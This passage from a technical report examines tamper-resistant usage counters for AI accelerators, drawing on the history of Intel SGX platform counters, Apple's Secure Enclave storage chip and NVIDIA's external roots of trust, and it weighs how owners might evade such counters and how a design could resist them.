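Re-pairing at the manufacturer's workshop seems to be the best general choice. On-site repair could be acceptable if the order comes directly from the manufacturer, an elliptic-curve key protects K in transit, and an inspector is present for large batches. An offline tool would need authority to approve any new chip, so it would be as valuable to a cheating owner as a key shared across every board.

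The number of spare pairing fuses limits how many times an accelerator's counter chip can be replaced. If each accelerator can accept three replacement chips in its life, even a corrupt technician can reset its count only three times. The manufacturer should also compare failure rates between owners, since an owner whose counter chips fail ten times as often as everyone else's may be breaking them on purpose.

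## The record of Intel SGX platform counters

A paired accelerator needs its counter for as long as it stays in service, which may be longer than the supplier wants to support the counter. Intel once gave protected programs on PCs a monotonic counter, kept by a second processor in the chipset, and later removed it from its Linux software. The arrangement resembled the one proposed for accelerators, because a processor without non-volatile memory relied on another component to store a number. Intel's support staff attributed the removal to the server market and licensing. They did not cite the counters' speed or wear, which researchers had complained about.

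### Why enclaves needed an outside counter

Intel Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects a program's enclave even from the operating system, but the enclave's memory is lost when the enclave stops. To save data, the enclave seals it (encrypts it with a key that depends on the CPU and the enclave's identity) and gives it to the operating system to store. The operating system cannot read or change the sealed data, but it can return an older copy.

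*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes an attacker who spends a bank balance guarded by an enclave, restores the earlier sealed copy and spends it again. When a forum user asked whether SGX could prevent such attacks, an Intel employee replied that the CPU did not do so directly and recommended the counter and clock in the chipset's management engine.

Cen and Zhang explain the commercial need for trusted counters and clocks in *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services*, a 2017 Intel white paper. A media licence may allow a fixed number of plays or expire on a certain date, and an enclave cannot enforce either limit without a trusted counter or clock. An accelerator's usage licence poses the same problem.

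### One increment, from enclave to storage

The management engine is a small processor in the chipset with its own firmware, a battery-backed clock and storage designed to resist replay. Applications used it through an Intel enclave, the Platform Service Enclave (PSE). The PSE kept a database of every application's counters, and the engine stored only a hash of that database. Cen and Zhang call these virtual counters because the PSE implemented them in software.

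The PSE arranged the counters in a tree, in which each node held a hash of the two below it. The hash at the top was:

rootHash = H(leftHash ‖ rightHash ‖ pairingNonce ‖ epoch)

The pairing nonce identified the link between this PSE and this engine. The epoch was a random number that the engine replaced whenever it detected that its replay protection had failed.

An increment went through six steps:

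1. The application's enclave opened a secure session with the PSE and asked it to raise a particular counter.
2. The PSE read that counter from its database, along with the hashes it needed to recalculate the root.
3. It fetched the last saved root hash from the engine and compared the two. An old copy of the database would fail this check.
4. It raised the counter, recalculated the hashes up to the root and wrote the changes to the database.
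5. It sent the new root hash to the engine, which saved it in the protected storage.
6. The application's enclave could then seal its data together with the new count.

An accelerator maker copying this design would need a rule for power cuts between the fourth and fifth steps, because a database newer than the saved hash fails the comparison just as an older one does.

The table marks the components that the application's enclave had to trust.

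| Component | Location | Part in the increment | Trusted to keep the count honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Processor | Protects both enclaves | Yes |
| PSE | Processor | Keeps and checks the database | Yes |
| Background service that hosts the PSE | Operating system | Carries messages | No |
| Management engine's driver and interface service | Operating system | Carry messages | No |
| Platform services applet | Management engine | Gives the PSE access to the protected storage | Yes |
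| Engine's hardware and firmware | Chipset | Run the applet and protect the storage | Yes |
| Intel's certificate server | Internet | Certifies the PSE before pairing | Yes, at pairing |

The untrusted components could still block the service, as an interposer can on an accelerator board. Matetic and colleagues also raise a concern about the storage, a flash chip on an SPI bus outside the CPU that held both the counters and the PC's startup firmware. The owner could reach this chip with a flash programmer, so the engine had to detect any old contents restored to it.

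The PSE and the engine paired after the PC left the factory. The PSE proved to an Intel server that it was genuine and received a certificate, while the engine already had a key from manufacture. The two then checked each other's credentials and agreed on a long-term secret. At every later start, they combined that secret with fresh nonces to make session keys, much as a TPM and an accelerator could with the password K.

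All the counters on a PC shared one root hash, so creating, incrementing or deleting any of them required another write to the engine's storage. One busy program could wear out the storage that every other program relied on.

### What researchers measured

Matetic and colleagues found that incrementing an SGX counter took 80 to 250 ms and reading one took 60 to 140 ms, depending on the model of computer. The memory that stores the counters became unusable after 1.05 million writes, which takes about three days at one write every 250 ms, or two years at one write a minute.

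In *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues measured an average of 60 ms per counter increment on Windows and cited about 95 ms from Strackx and Piessens's *Ariadne*. Gregor and colleagues give a limit of 20 increments a second and estimate that a new increment would take about 75 ms on average, because a program may first have to wait for one already in progress.

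| Source of the figure | Increment | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Matetic and colleagues, tests on different models | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms |
| Brandenburger and colleagues, test on Windows | 60 ms on average | Not given |
| Strackx and Piessens, cited by Brandenburger and colleagues | About 95 ms | Not given |
| Gregor and colleagues, stated limit | At least 50 ms | Not given |

The spread probably reflects different computers, since Matetic and colleagues found large differences between models. *CRISP* lists the same lifespan and two ranges as *ROTE*, so its figures don't independently confirm those in *ROTE*.

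Brandenburger and colleagues also tested how such a delay affects a server. Their Linux version of SGX did not yet support the counters, so they simulated one with a 60 ms pause at each increment. They ran a small database in an enclave on a Dell desktop, with up to 32 simulated clients sending equal numbers of reads and writes. The database handled about 12 operations a second regardless of the number of clients. Their own method, in which the clients help detect old data, was 96 to 2,063 times faster when it batched requests.

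That result is a serious problem for a database that increments a counter on every request, but it matters little for an accelerator that does so every nine minutes, because a 250 ms delay would take up less than 0.05% of each interval. Wear is the more relevant limit. Over five years, 1.05 million writes allow one increment every 150 seconds, which is within the range that researchers quote for TPMs.

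A counter on a separate chip can be faster than one close to the CPU. Chakraborty and colleagues' test on a discrete TPM took less than a quarter as long as the fastest increment reported in *ROTE*, even though the test also included a read.

### How the counters could vanish

Matetic and colleagues found that reinstalling Intel's SGX software or removing the battery that powers the chipset's clock and settings deleted every counter on the PC. After a reinstallation, the software had to contact an Intel server before the counters would work again.

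According to Cen and Zhang, the PSE discarded its counters and started an empty database if it lost its pairing or found the database corrupted, because it could no longer prove that any count was current. They tell programmers to make their enclaves detect a missing counter. Each counter had a unique identifier, so an enclave could seal that identifier with its data and reject the data if the counter no longer existed.

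Intel's *Monotonic Counters*, a guide for programmers who write applets for the management engine, describes a related protected counter. On PCs that keep this counter in SPI flash and have a battery, clearing the chipset's settings resets it to zero. An attacker with a copy of data saved when the counter was at 40 could reset the counter, make the applet update its data 40 times to bring the count back, and then restore the copy. The random epoch in the SGX design prevents this, because a reset changes the epoch and invalidates the whole database. An accelerator maker who uses battery-backed memory should likewise tie each count to a random value that changes if the power is lost.

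The same guide limits each applet to 100 increments or resets before it needs a restart or a 24-hour wait, because writes wear out the flash. An accelerator that recorded an interval every nine minutes would reach the limit in 15 hours. The limit would barely hinder a hostile owner, who can restart the machine to get another 100. Matetic and colleagues made far more writes than the limit allows, so Intel apparently did not apply it to the SGX service.

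The guide also warns that some PCs without a battery have no replay protection for counters in SPI flash. Two machines could therefore support the same counter command but differ greatly in security. A regulator would need to know how each accelerator board stores its count, as well as which commands it supports.

### The withdrawal

The first gap in support was on servers. Intel introduced the Linux version of the service in release 1.8 of its SGX software but did not support it on Xeon E3 or later servers, according to its release notes (Intel, 2026). Intel also states on a support page that server hardware has no PSE.

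The service then became hard to obtain on Linux PCs. A developer called Yi ran Intel's sample program for sealed data, which reported that the counter was not supported. An Intel employee replied that the service needed another program, the iCLS client, which Intel was not distributing for Linux "due to multiple factors". The exchange appears to predate the formal removal, because the employee did not mention it.

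Intel's sources then give different version numbers for the removal. According to the 2026 release notes, release 2.7.100 of the Linux platform software dropped the two parts of the platform service, and programs that called the service from then on received an error. Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, a support page last reviewed in August 2021, instead dates the end of Linux support to version 2.9 of the software development kit (SDK). Both could be right if Intel removed the working parts first and took the remaining functions out of the SDK later. Version 2.8, which is sometimes given, comes from a question by the forum user Jangid__Mohit_Kumar that Intel's employee did not correct.

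The service lasted longer on Windows. The platform software that Intel (2019) released in July still included an enclave for setting up platform services. According to the 2021 support page, the counters remained available on Windows 10. An Intel employee told Jangid__Mohit_Kumar in a forum reply that the company no longer supported them on any platform, but the employee was probably wrong about Windows, because the support page and another forum reply contradict the claim.

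Windows support is now ending too. In August 2026, Intel (2026) repeated a notice that it expected to stop updating the Windows SDK and platform software by the end of the year. The notice covers all of SGX on Windows, including the software that provides the counters. Installed copies may keep working, but users should not expect further security fixes.

New counters may already be difficult to set up on a Windows PC. Before pairing with the management engine, the PSE had to authenticate to an Intel server using EPID. Intel closed its public EPID attestation service in April 2025. If Intel also closed the server that certifies the PSE, a PC that lost its pairing could not pair again. Intel has not confirmed that it closed that server.

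The Linux counters have not returned. Release 2.28 removed the remaining EPID functions, and Intel lists only wider system support, security hardening and bug fixes for release 2.29. New hardware is also unlikely to bring them back. According to *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026), Intel has deprecated SGX in its latest desktop CPUs but still offers it on servers, which lack the counter service.

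### The reasons Intel gave

The clearest explanation for the removal of platform services is in the Intel employee's exchange with Jangid__Mohit_Kumar. The employee wrote that Intel decided to remove them everywhere because servers, the biggest market for SGX, had no suitable management engine. Jangid__Mohit_Kumar asked whether the decision was therefore about the market and not security, and the employee agreed.

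The same employee gave another forum user, SunnySun, a reason that applied only to Linux. PC makers had to accept a licence for platform services, which they could do when they installed Windows at the factory but not when customers installed Linux themselves. This would explain why the Windows version lasted longer.

These are replies from customer support, not a formal account of the decision, and they do not fully agree, but both concern supplying the service. Researchers called the counters impractical because of their speed and lifespan. Intel may have known of those complaints but did not cite them as a reason.

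### Intel's suggested replacements

Intel's support page noted that some cloud providers used a TPM for counters and a remote server for trusted time. It advised programmers to call these outside sources from the ordinary part of their application and pass the result to the enclave. The ordinary part runs under the operating system, so an attacker who controls the machine could change the result before it reaches the enclave. Intel's employee confirmed that SGX had never had a secure path to a TPM.

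A programmer could build that path with an authenticated session, and the enclave could seal the password for its TPM counter. But without factory pairing, the enclave would need another trustworthy way to choose its TPM.

The employee also suggested that an enclave could get the time from a trusted server over an encrypted connection and use it as a counter. As with timestamps in a usage log, the time would not show that later data is missing, so the server would also have to store the latest version.

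*ROTE* uses other machines in this way. When an enclave saves its state, it sends a new count to enclaves on several other computers, and after a restart it asks them for the latest value. The required number of machines is:

n = f + 2u + 1

f is the number of machines that an attacker may have compromised, and u is the number that may be unavailable. Tolerating one compromised machine and one unavailable machine takes four machines in total. The method avoids writing to a hardware counter on each update, and an update took 1 to 2 ms on a local network.

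An accelerator's owner may control all the machines in a data centre, which weakens this approach. Matetic and colleagues show that an attacker can defeat it only by resetting every participating machine to its initial state. An auditor who had seen an earlier usage count would easily notice such a reset. But the owner might also compromise more machines than the design tolerates, so a regulator would probably want some of the machines outside the owner's control.

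### Software that depended on the counters

*PALÆMON*, a system by Gregor and colleagues, relied on an SGX platform counter for its startup check and cannot make that check without a replacement counter. It needs only one increment per start, so its developers could substitute a TPM without losing much speed, provided they also protected the messages to the TPM.

*Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) presents a library, more closely tied to Intel's service, that moved an enclave and its counters to another computer. The library added the old counter's value to the new counter's reading as an offset, much like the signed starting value for a replacement chip on an accelerator. It also deleted the original counter so that nobody could keep using the old copy of the enclave. Because the library called Intel's functions directly, it would need a different counter to work on current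 Linux releases.

A third system, *SvTPM* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), ran a virtual TPM for cloud customers inside an enclave. To stop an attacker from restoring an earlier count of wrong passwords, it offered a choice between a software counter and the SGX hardware counter. When Intel removed its service, only the software counter remained, and *SvTPM* also lost the PSE clock it used for trusted time.

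The developers of these research systems could adapt them or move on, but owners of consumer devices have fewer options. In the forum thread *Request for Intel SGX Platform Software (PSW) Installer for Windows*, a user named ahsan08 wanted to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC with a tenth-generation Intel processor. The SGX background service would not start, even with what Intel's staff believed were the latest drivers. The thread does not establish the cause or connect it to counters, but it shows how a PC with working hardware can become hard to use for protected content when the supporting software is difficult to install.

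### What this means for a counter on an accelerator board

Most PCs affected by the Linux removal still had a CPU with SGX and a management engine, but they lost their counters because Intel changed the software connecting the two. A security chip soldered to an accelerator's board would avoid this if the accelerator's own firmware sent commands directly to it. If the supplier stopped making the chip, those already on boards would keep counting.

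That protection depends on the accelerator running normally without the supplier's online services. An accelerator that has to fetch a certificate or licence from the supplier at each start would stop working once the supplier shut down the server. Pairing the chip and accelerator at the factory with a lasting secret avoids this. The accelerator's maker must also support the chip in every later firmware release, since an update could make a working counter inaccessible.

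Release 2.7.100 removed the counters on Linux, and release 2.9.100 later fixed a security flaw, CVE-2020-0551. Linux users who kept older software for its counters would have missed that fix. When SunnySun asked about installing an older version, Intel advised against it for security reasons and added that it did not provide the necessary Linux drivers.

Losing a counter would matter more for an accelerator, because the accelerator should stop when its counter does not respond. If a supplier withdrew a service that 100,000 accelerators needed, the maker would have to let them all stop or issue firmware that worked without the counter. Owners would press for the firmware, which would benefit those who wanted to hide usage. A regulator should therefore require the maker to show, before sale, that the counter can work for the board's whole life without outside help.

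The accelerator still has to limit its writes because soldering and pairing do not make a counter faster or more durable. Before the counter chip goes out of production, the accelerator's maker should buy enough spares to replace those that fail early. Spares would not help with a security flaw discovered later, so the purchase contract should also commit the supplier to firmware fixes for as long as the accelerators remain in use.

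## Counter and security chips in phones, servers and accelerator systems

Apple already pairs a large processor with a small chip that keeps a protected count, but that count limits passcode guesses and resets to zero after each correct one. NVIDIA has placed a security chip beside each GPU in some servers. Its public documents describe firmware checks but no usage record. NVIDIA might be able to add a usage counter to those boards through firmware, but boards without such a chip probably need a new design.

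### Apple's paired storage chip

The Secure Enclave is a security processor inside Apple's main chips. It has no permanent storage of its own, so it keeps data in a separate chip, as an accelerator with an external counter would. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, the two communicate over a dedicated I2C bus that no other component can use.

With older processors such as the A11, the separate chip is an EEPROM, a small rewritable memory without security hardware, and only its private wiring prevents other components from accessing it. From the A12 onwards, Apple uses a Secure Storage Component instead. This chip has permanent startup code, a random-number generator, a unique key and sensors for physical tampering, and it exchanges encrypted and authenticated messages with the Enclave. Apple does not explain the change, but an accelerator designer would have good reason to do the same,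 because private wiring offers little protection against an owner who can probe the board with lab equipment.

The Enclave also generates a secret number during manufacture and burns it into fuses without revealing it to Apple. Apple describes the two chips as paired but does not publish the pairing procedure or the protocol. A board designer can use Apple's products as a precedent for the arrangement but cannot check how they handle a lost message or a replaced chip.

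Devices first released since autumn 2020 have a second version of the chip, with "counter lockboxes". Each lockbox holds a 128-bit random salt, a 128-bit value for checking the passcode, an 8-bit count and an 8-bit limit. When somebody enters a passcode, the chips use the lockbox as follows:

1. The Enclave combines the passcode with its fused secret and sends the result to the storage chip.
2. The storage chip raises the count.
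3. If the count is now over the limit, which is 10 on an iPhone, the chip erases the lockbox and the user's data becomes unreadable.
4. Otherwise, the chip calculates a check value from the Enclave's message, its own key and the salt.
5. If that value matches the stored one, the chip releases a secret needed to decrypt the data and sets the count to zero.

Because the counter goes up before each guess is checked, a thief cannot keep a wrong guess from being counted by cutting the power. Counting each interval of an accelerator's operation before the interval starts works the same way.

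### Counting guesses and counting use

An 8-bit counter is enough for ten guesses, but an accelerator that recorded an interval every nine minutes would fill it in 38 hours. The reset in the last step would also be unacceptable in a usage counter.

The phone's passcode counter and the accelerator's counter might wear at similar rates. Someone who correctly enters a passcode 20 times a day changes the count 40 times, because each entry raises it and then clears it. An accelerator counting nine-minute intervals would make 160 changes a day. Apple gives no speed or endurance figures for its chip, so it can't be used to determine how often an accelerator could write.

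A more important difference is that the phone needs a secret from the storage chip to decrypt its data, so a thief who removes the chip, or fits an interposer that falsely reports success, still cannot read the data. An accelerator can do arithmetic without any secret, so its firmware has to block operation when the counter does not respond. The accelerator's maker could copy part of Apple's method by encrypting the firmware with a key held in the counter chip. The accelerator could not start without the chip, but it would still have to check the count before each interval.

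The penalty also has to differ, because erasing a usage record would help an accelerator's owner.

Apple's handling of restarts is easier to adopt for accelerators. After several wrong passcode guesses, the Secure Enclave makes the user wait before trying again, and restarting the device during the wait restarts the timer for that period. A nine-minute wait at each start to protect an accelerator's counter from wear would work similarly, although phone users wait only after wrong guesses.

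### Security chips beside NVIDIA's GPUs

The closest equivalent in a data centre is an external root of trust (ERoT), a separate chip that checks another chip's firmware before it runs. NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* lists 17 of them in a DGX H100, a server with eight H100 GPUs. Each GPU has its own, and the other nine are for the startup firmware, two management controllers, five switches and a programmable logic chip.

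A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* explains that the ERoT controls the board's flash memory, starts first, and checks the firmware for the GPU's internal security processor, which then checks the same firmware again. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) attributes this account to an NVIDIA engineer and identifies the ERoT as Microchip's CEC1736. In Dell's support notice *PowerEdge*, the H100's ERoT firmware has "cec1736" in its file name, which points to the same chip.

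The CEC1736 has much of what an external counter needs. Microchip's *CEC173x Data Brief* (2022) lists a 96 MHz processor, 2 or 4 megabytes of flash inside the package, a random-number generator, key storage and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature. It does not list a monotonic counter, although Mouser's *Microchip Technology CEC1712 Cryptographic Embedded Controller* (2021) lists one for a related chip. Microchip may have left the counter out of the CEC1736 or not advertised it. The detailed manuals would probably settle this, but Microchip's *CEC173x Evaluation Board Users Guide* directs readers to technical material available only under a confidentiality agreement.

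An ERoT can also sign a report about itself and the chip it protects. NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements* lists the 64 entries in this report for a switch tray, the part of a GB200 system that connects its GPUs. Most of the entries in use are hashes of firmware, version numbers and fuse settings. One is a 32-bit count of how many times somebody has installed a debug token, which presumably unlocks testing functions. ERoT firmware can therefore already report a signed count, and NVIDIA lets a remote verifier supply a nonce. NVIDIA does not explain how the ERoT stores the count or protects it from rollback, and the list has no entry for computing work.

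At startup, the ERoT controls the flash, which gives it a connection to the GPU that bypasses the host's operating system. Microchip's chip also has ports that another processor could use to exchange messages with it after startup, but the public documents do not show whether NVIDIA wired them to the GPU.

The host can also reach the ERoT. Dell's notice concerns an ERoT update program that runs on the host and fails when the secure boot setting blocks direct hardware access. A counter in the ERoT would therefore need an authenticated session with the GPU, even if dedicated wires connected the two.

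Newer servers may lack this chip. NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* for the DGX B300 lists seven ERoTs, none of them for a GPU. This is only suggestive, because a firmware list may omit chips that are on the board. The reason may be that the GPU's internal root of trust now does the job alone. Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes an internal root-of-trust processor in both the H100's generation and the B300's. If NVIDIA has dropped the external chip, it has simplified the board but removed the most convenient place for an external counter.

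### Cerberus, Titan and the server's TPM

Microsoft's Cerberus protects a server's baseboard management controller (BMC), the small computer administrators use to monitor and repair the machine. Russinovich explains that Cerberus enforces the integrity of the BMC's firmware and stops malware from persisting there. His description mentions neither a link to an accelerator nor a usage counter. Google's Titan does a similar job in Google's own servers, but it is unclear whether an accelerator there has a private link to a Titan chip or could use the chip to keep a count.

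A server's TPM has counters, but it belongs to the CPU. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists the TPM on the motherboard tray and the GPUs' ERoTs on a separate GPU tray.

| Chip | What it serves | Link to an accelerator outside the host's control | Monotonic counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERoT beside an H100 | One GPU | Yes at startup; unclear afterwards | None advertised |
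| ERoTs listed for the DGX B300 | Management chips, switches and startup firmware | None listed for the GPUs | None advertised |
| Cerberus | The server's BMC | None described | None described |
| Titan | Google's servers | Unclear | Unclear whether an accelerator could use one |
| Motherboard TPM | The server's CPU | No | Yes, under TPM 2.0 |

### What an NVIDIA GPU remembers without power

Public documents describe several kinds of permanent state on or beside an H100. According to Gu and colleagues, each GPU has a unique identity key stored in fuses. NVIDIA can also burn some fuses after sale. On certain GPUs of the H100's generation, it uses them to permanently disable faulty memory channels so that the owner doesn't have to return the GPU.

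NVIDIA GPUs keep settings that have to survive a restart in a rewritable memory called the InfoROM. These include the settings for error correction and for confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the server's operator. According to Linux kernel documentation, software can change these settings through the GPU's security processor without a firmware update. Gu and colleagues describe the confidential-computing setting as stored in an EEPROM attached to the GPU, which is probably the same memory. The documentation does not specify how much space is free, how many writes the memory survives or whether the GPU would detect an old copy written back with a chip programmer. Unless NVIDIA confirms that the GPU would detect an old copy, the InfoROM can't be assumed to be any safer for a usage count than the flash chip in the rollback example.

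The H100 also reports a running total of corrected memory errors. Dell's *NVIDIA H100 GPU nvidia-smi output reports incorrect aggregate SRAM correctable value* describes a case where this total appeared as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest unsigned 64-bit integer. A miscalculation caused this, and a new driver fixed it. Because a host driver can misreport such a total, the GPU should sign a usage count before the driver handles it.

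Board makers may have better information. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* identifies the management specification for eight-GPU boards of the H100's generation only by a number in the company's NVOnline system. Gu and colleagues had to work out much of the GPU's security design by watching its drivers and reading patents, and some of their conclusions remain uncertain.

### Adding a counter through firmware

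A firmware-only counter looks possible on H100 boards that have an ERoT for each GPU, although nobody has demonstrated one. NVIDIA would have to make three changes:

1. New ERoT firmware would keep a count in the flash inside the chip's package.
2. New GPU firmware would open an authenticated session with the ERoT, raise the count before each interval of work and stop if it received no valid reply.
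3. NVIDIA would sign a statement naming the GPU and its ERoT, and the GPU would accept no other ERoT.

Flash wear need not be an obstacle. Firmware can typically change serial flash one bit at a time and erase it in blocks of 4 kilobytes. If the ERoT's flash works this way, one block could record 32,768 increments between erasures. Counting nine-minute intervals for five years would need nine erasures, and counting every second would need fewer than 5,000. The firmware would need a second block to preserve the count if power were cut during an erasure.

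An owner who opened the package might still reach the flash and restore its old contents. The ERoT could guard against this with its one-time memory, which holds 8,192 bits. Even if every bit were available, the counter could take only one permanent step about every five hours over five years.

The third change is necessary because an ERoT's certificate identifies that chip but does not show which GPU it is paired with. Every ERoT has a certificate that leads back to NVIDIA's own root, and NVIDIA supports no other maker's certificates (NVIDIA, 2026). A regulator would therefore depend on NVIDIA to identify the chips. NVIDIA could also burn a fuse in each GPU to record the pairing, if a suitable one is free. It would have to update its verification software first, because GPUs with repaired memory failed checks under older drivers that did not account for the altered fuses.

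The main technical uncertainty is whether the GPU and the ERoT can exchange messages while the GPU is working. If the only route runs through the host, the session must withstand interference from the host. Gu and colleagues found that in the H100's confidential-computing mode, the GPU and its driver encrypt the contents of their commands but leave the positions in the command queue exposed. A hostile host might therefore reorder, repeat or drop commands. A fresh authenticated read of the counter after each increment would reveal a dropped or repeated command.

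Only NVIDIA could carry out this plan, because the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Owners would also have to install the new firmware. NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* explains that new ERoT firmware takes effect only after somebody cuts all mains power to the server. An owner who wanted to avoid the count could decline the update. A regulator could detect this by asking for a signed report of the firmware version, and fuses could stop an owner from returning to old firmware after updating. Neither measure would force an owner who ignores the regulator to install the update. The count would also omit any use before the update.

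For GPUs without their own ERoT, new firmware could in principle use the motherboard's TPM. The host would carry messages between the GPU and the TPM, but it could not forge them if NVIDIA had paired the two. This would probably be a poor permanent solution, because eight GPUs would share one TPM's limited writes, and a failed motherboard would stop all eight until NVIDIA paired them with the replacement's TPM.

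### When a new board or chip is necessary

A new board is the better answer where no security chip serves the accelerator alone. Firmware cannot add a chip or the wires to reach it, and soldering them onto boards already in use would mean recalling those boards. The accelerator chip itself could stay the same if it met four conditions:

- It has a secret in its fuses that differs from chip to chip.
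- Its security processor can use a port that connects to the counter.
- It has a reliable source of random numbers.
- Its maker can update the firmware that decides whether it may work.

The H100 meets the first condition and probably the third, judging by its confidential-computing mode. Its signed firmware should meet the fourth. The public documents do not identify a free port. A maker might connect a secure element to the wires that now serve the InfoROM, but only NVIDIA or a board maker with NVIDIA's specifications could confirm that this would work.

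The accelerator chip has to change if it fails any of these conditions, since a new board cannot give it a fused secret or an extra port. It also has to change if a regulator does not trust firmware to measure the work. An external chip protects only the number it receives, and flawed GPU firmware could send too few increments even over a secure session. A fixed circuit in the accelerator could count operations and block further work without a valid reply. This would remove the weakness, but only from accelerators made after the change.
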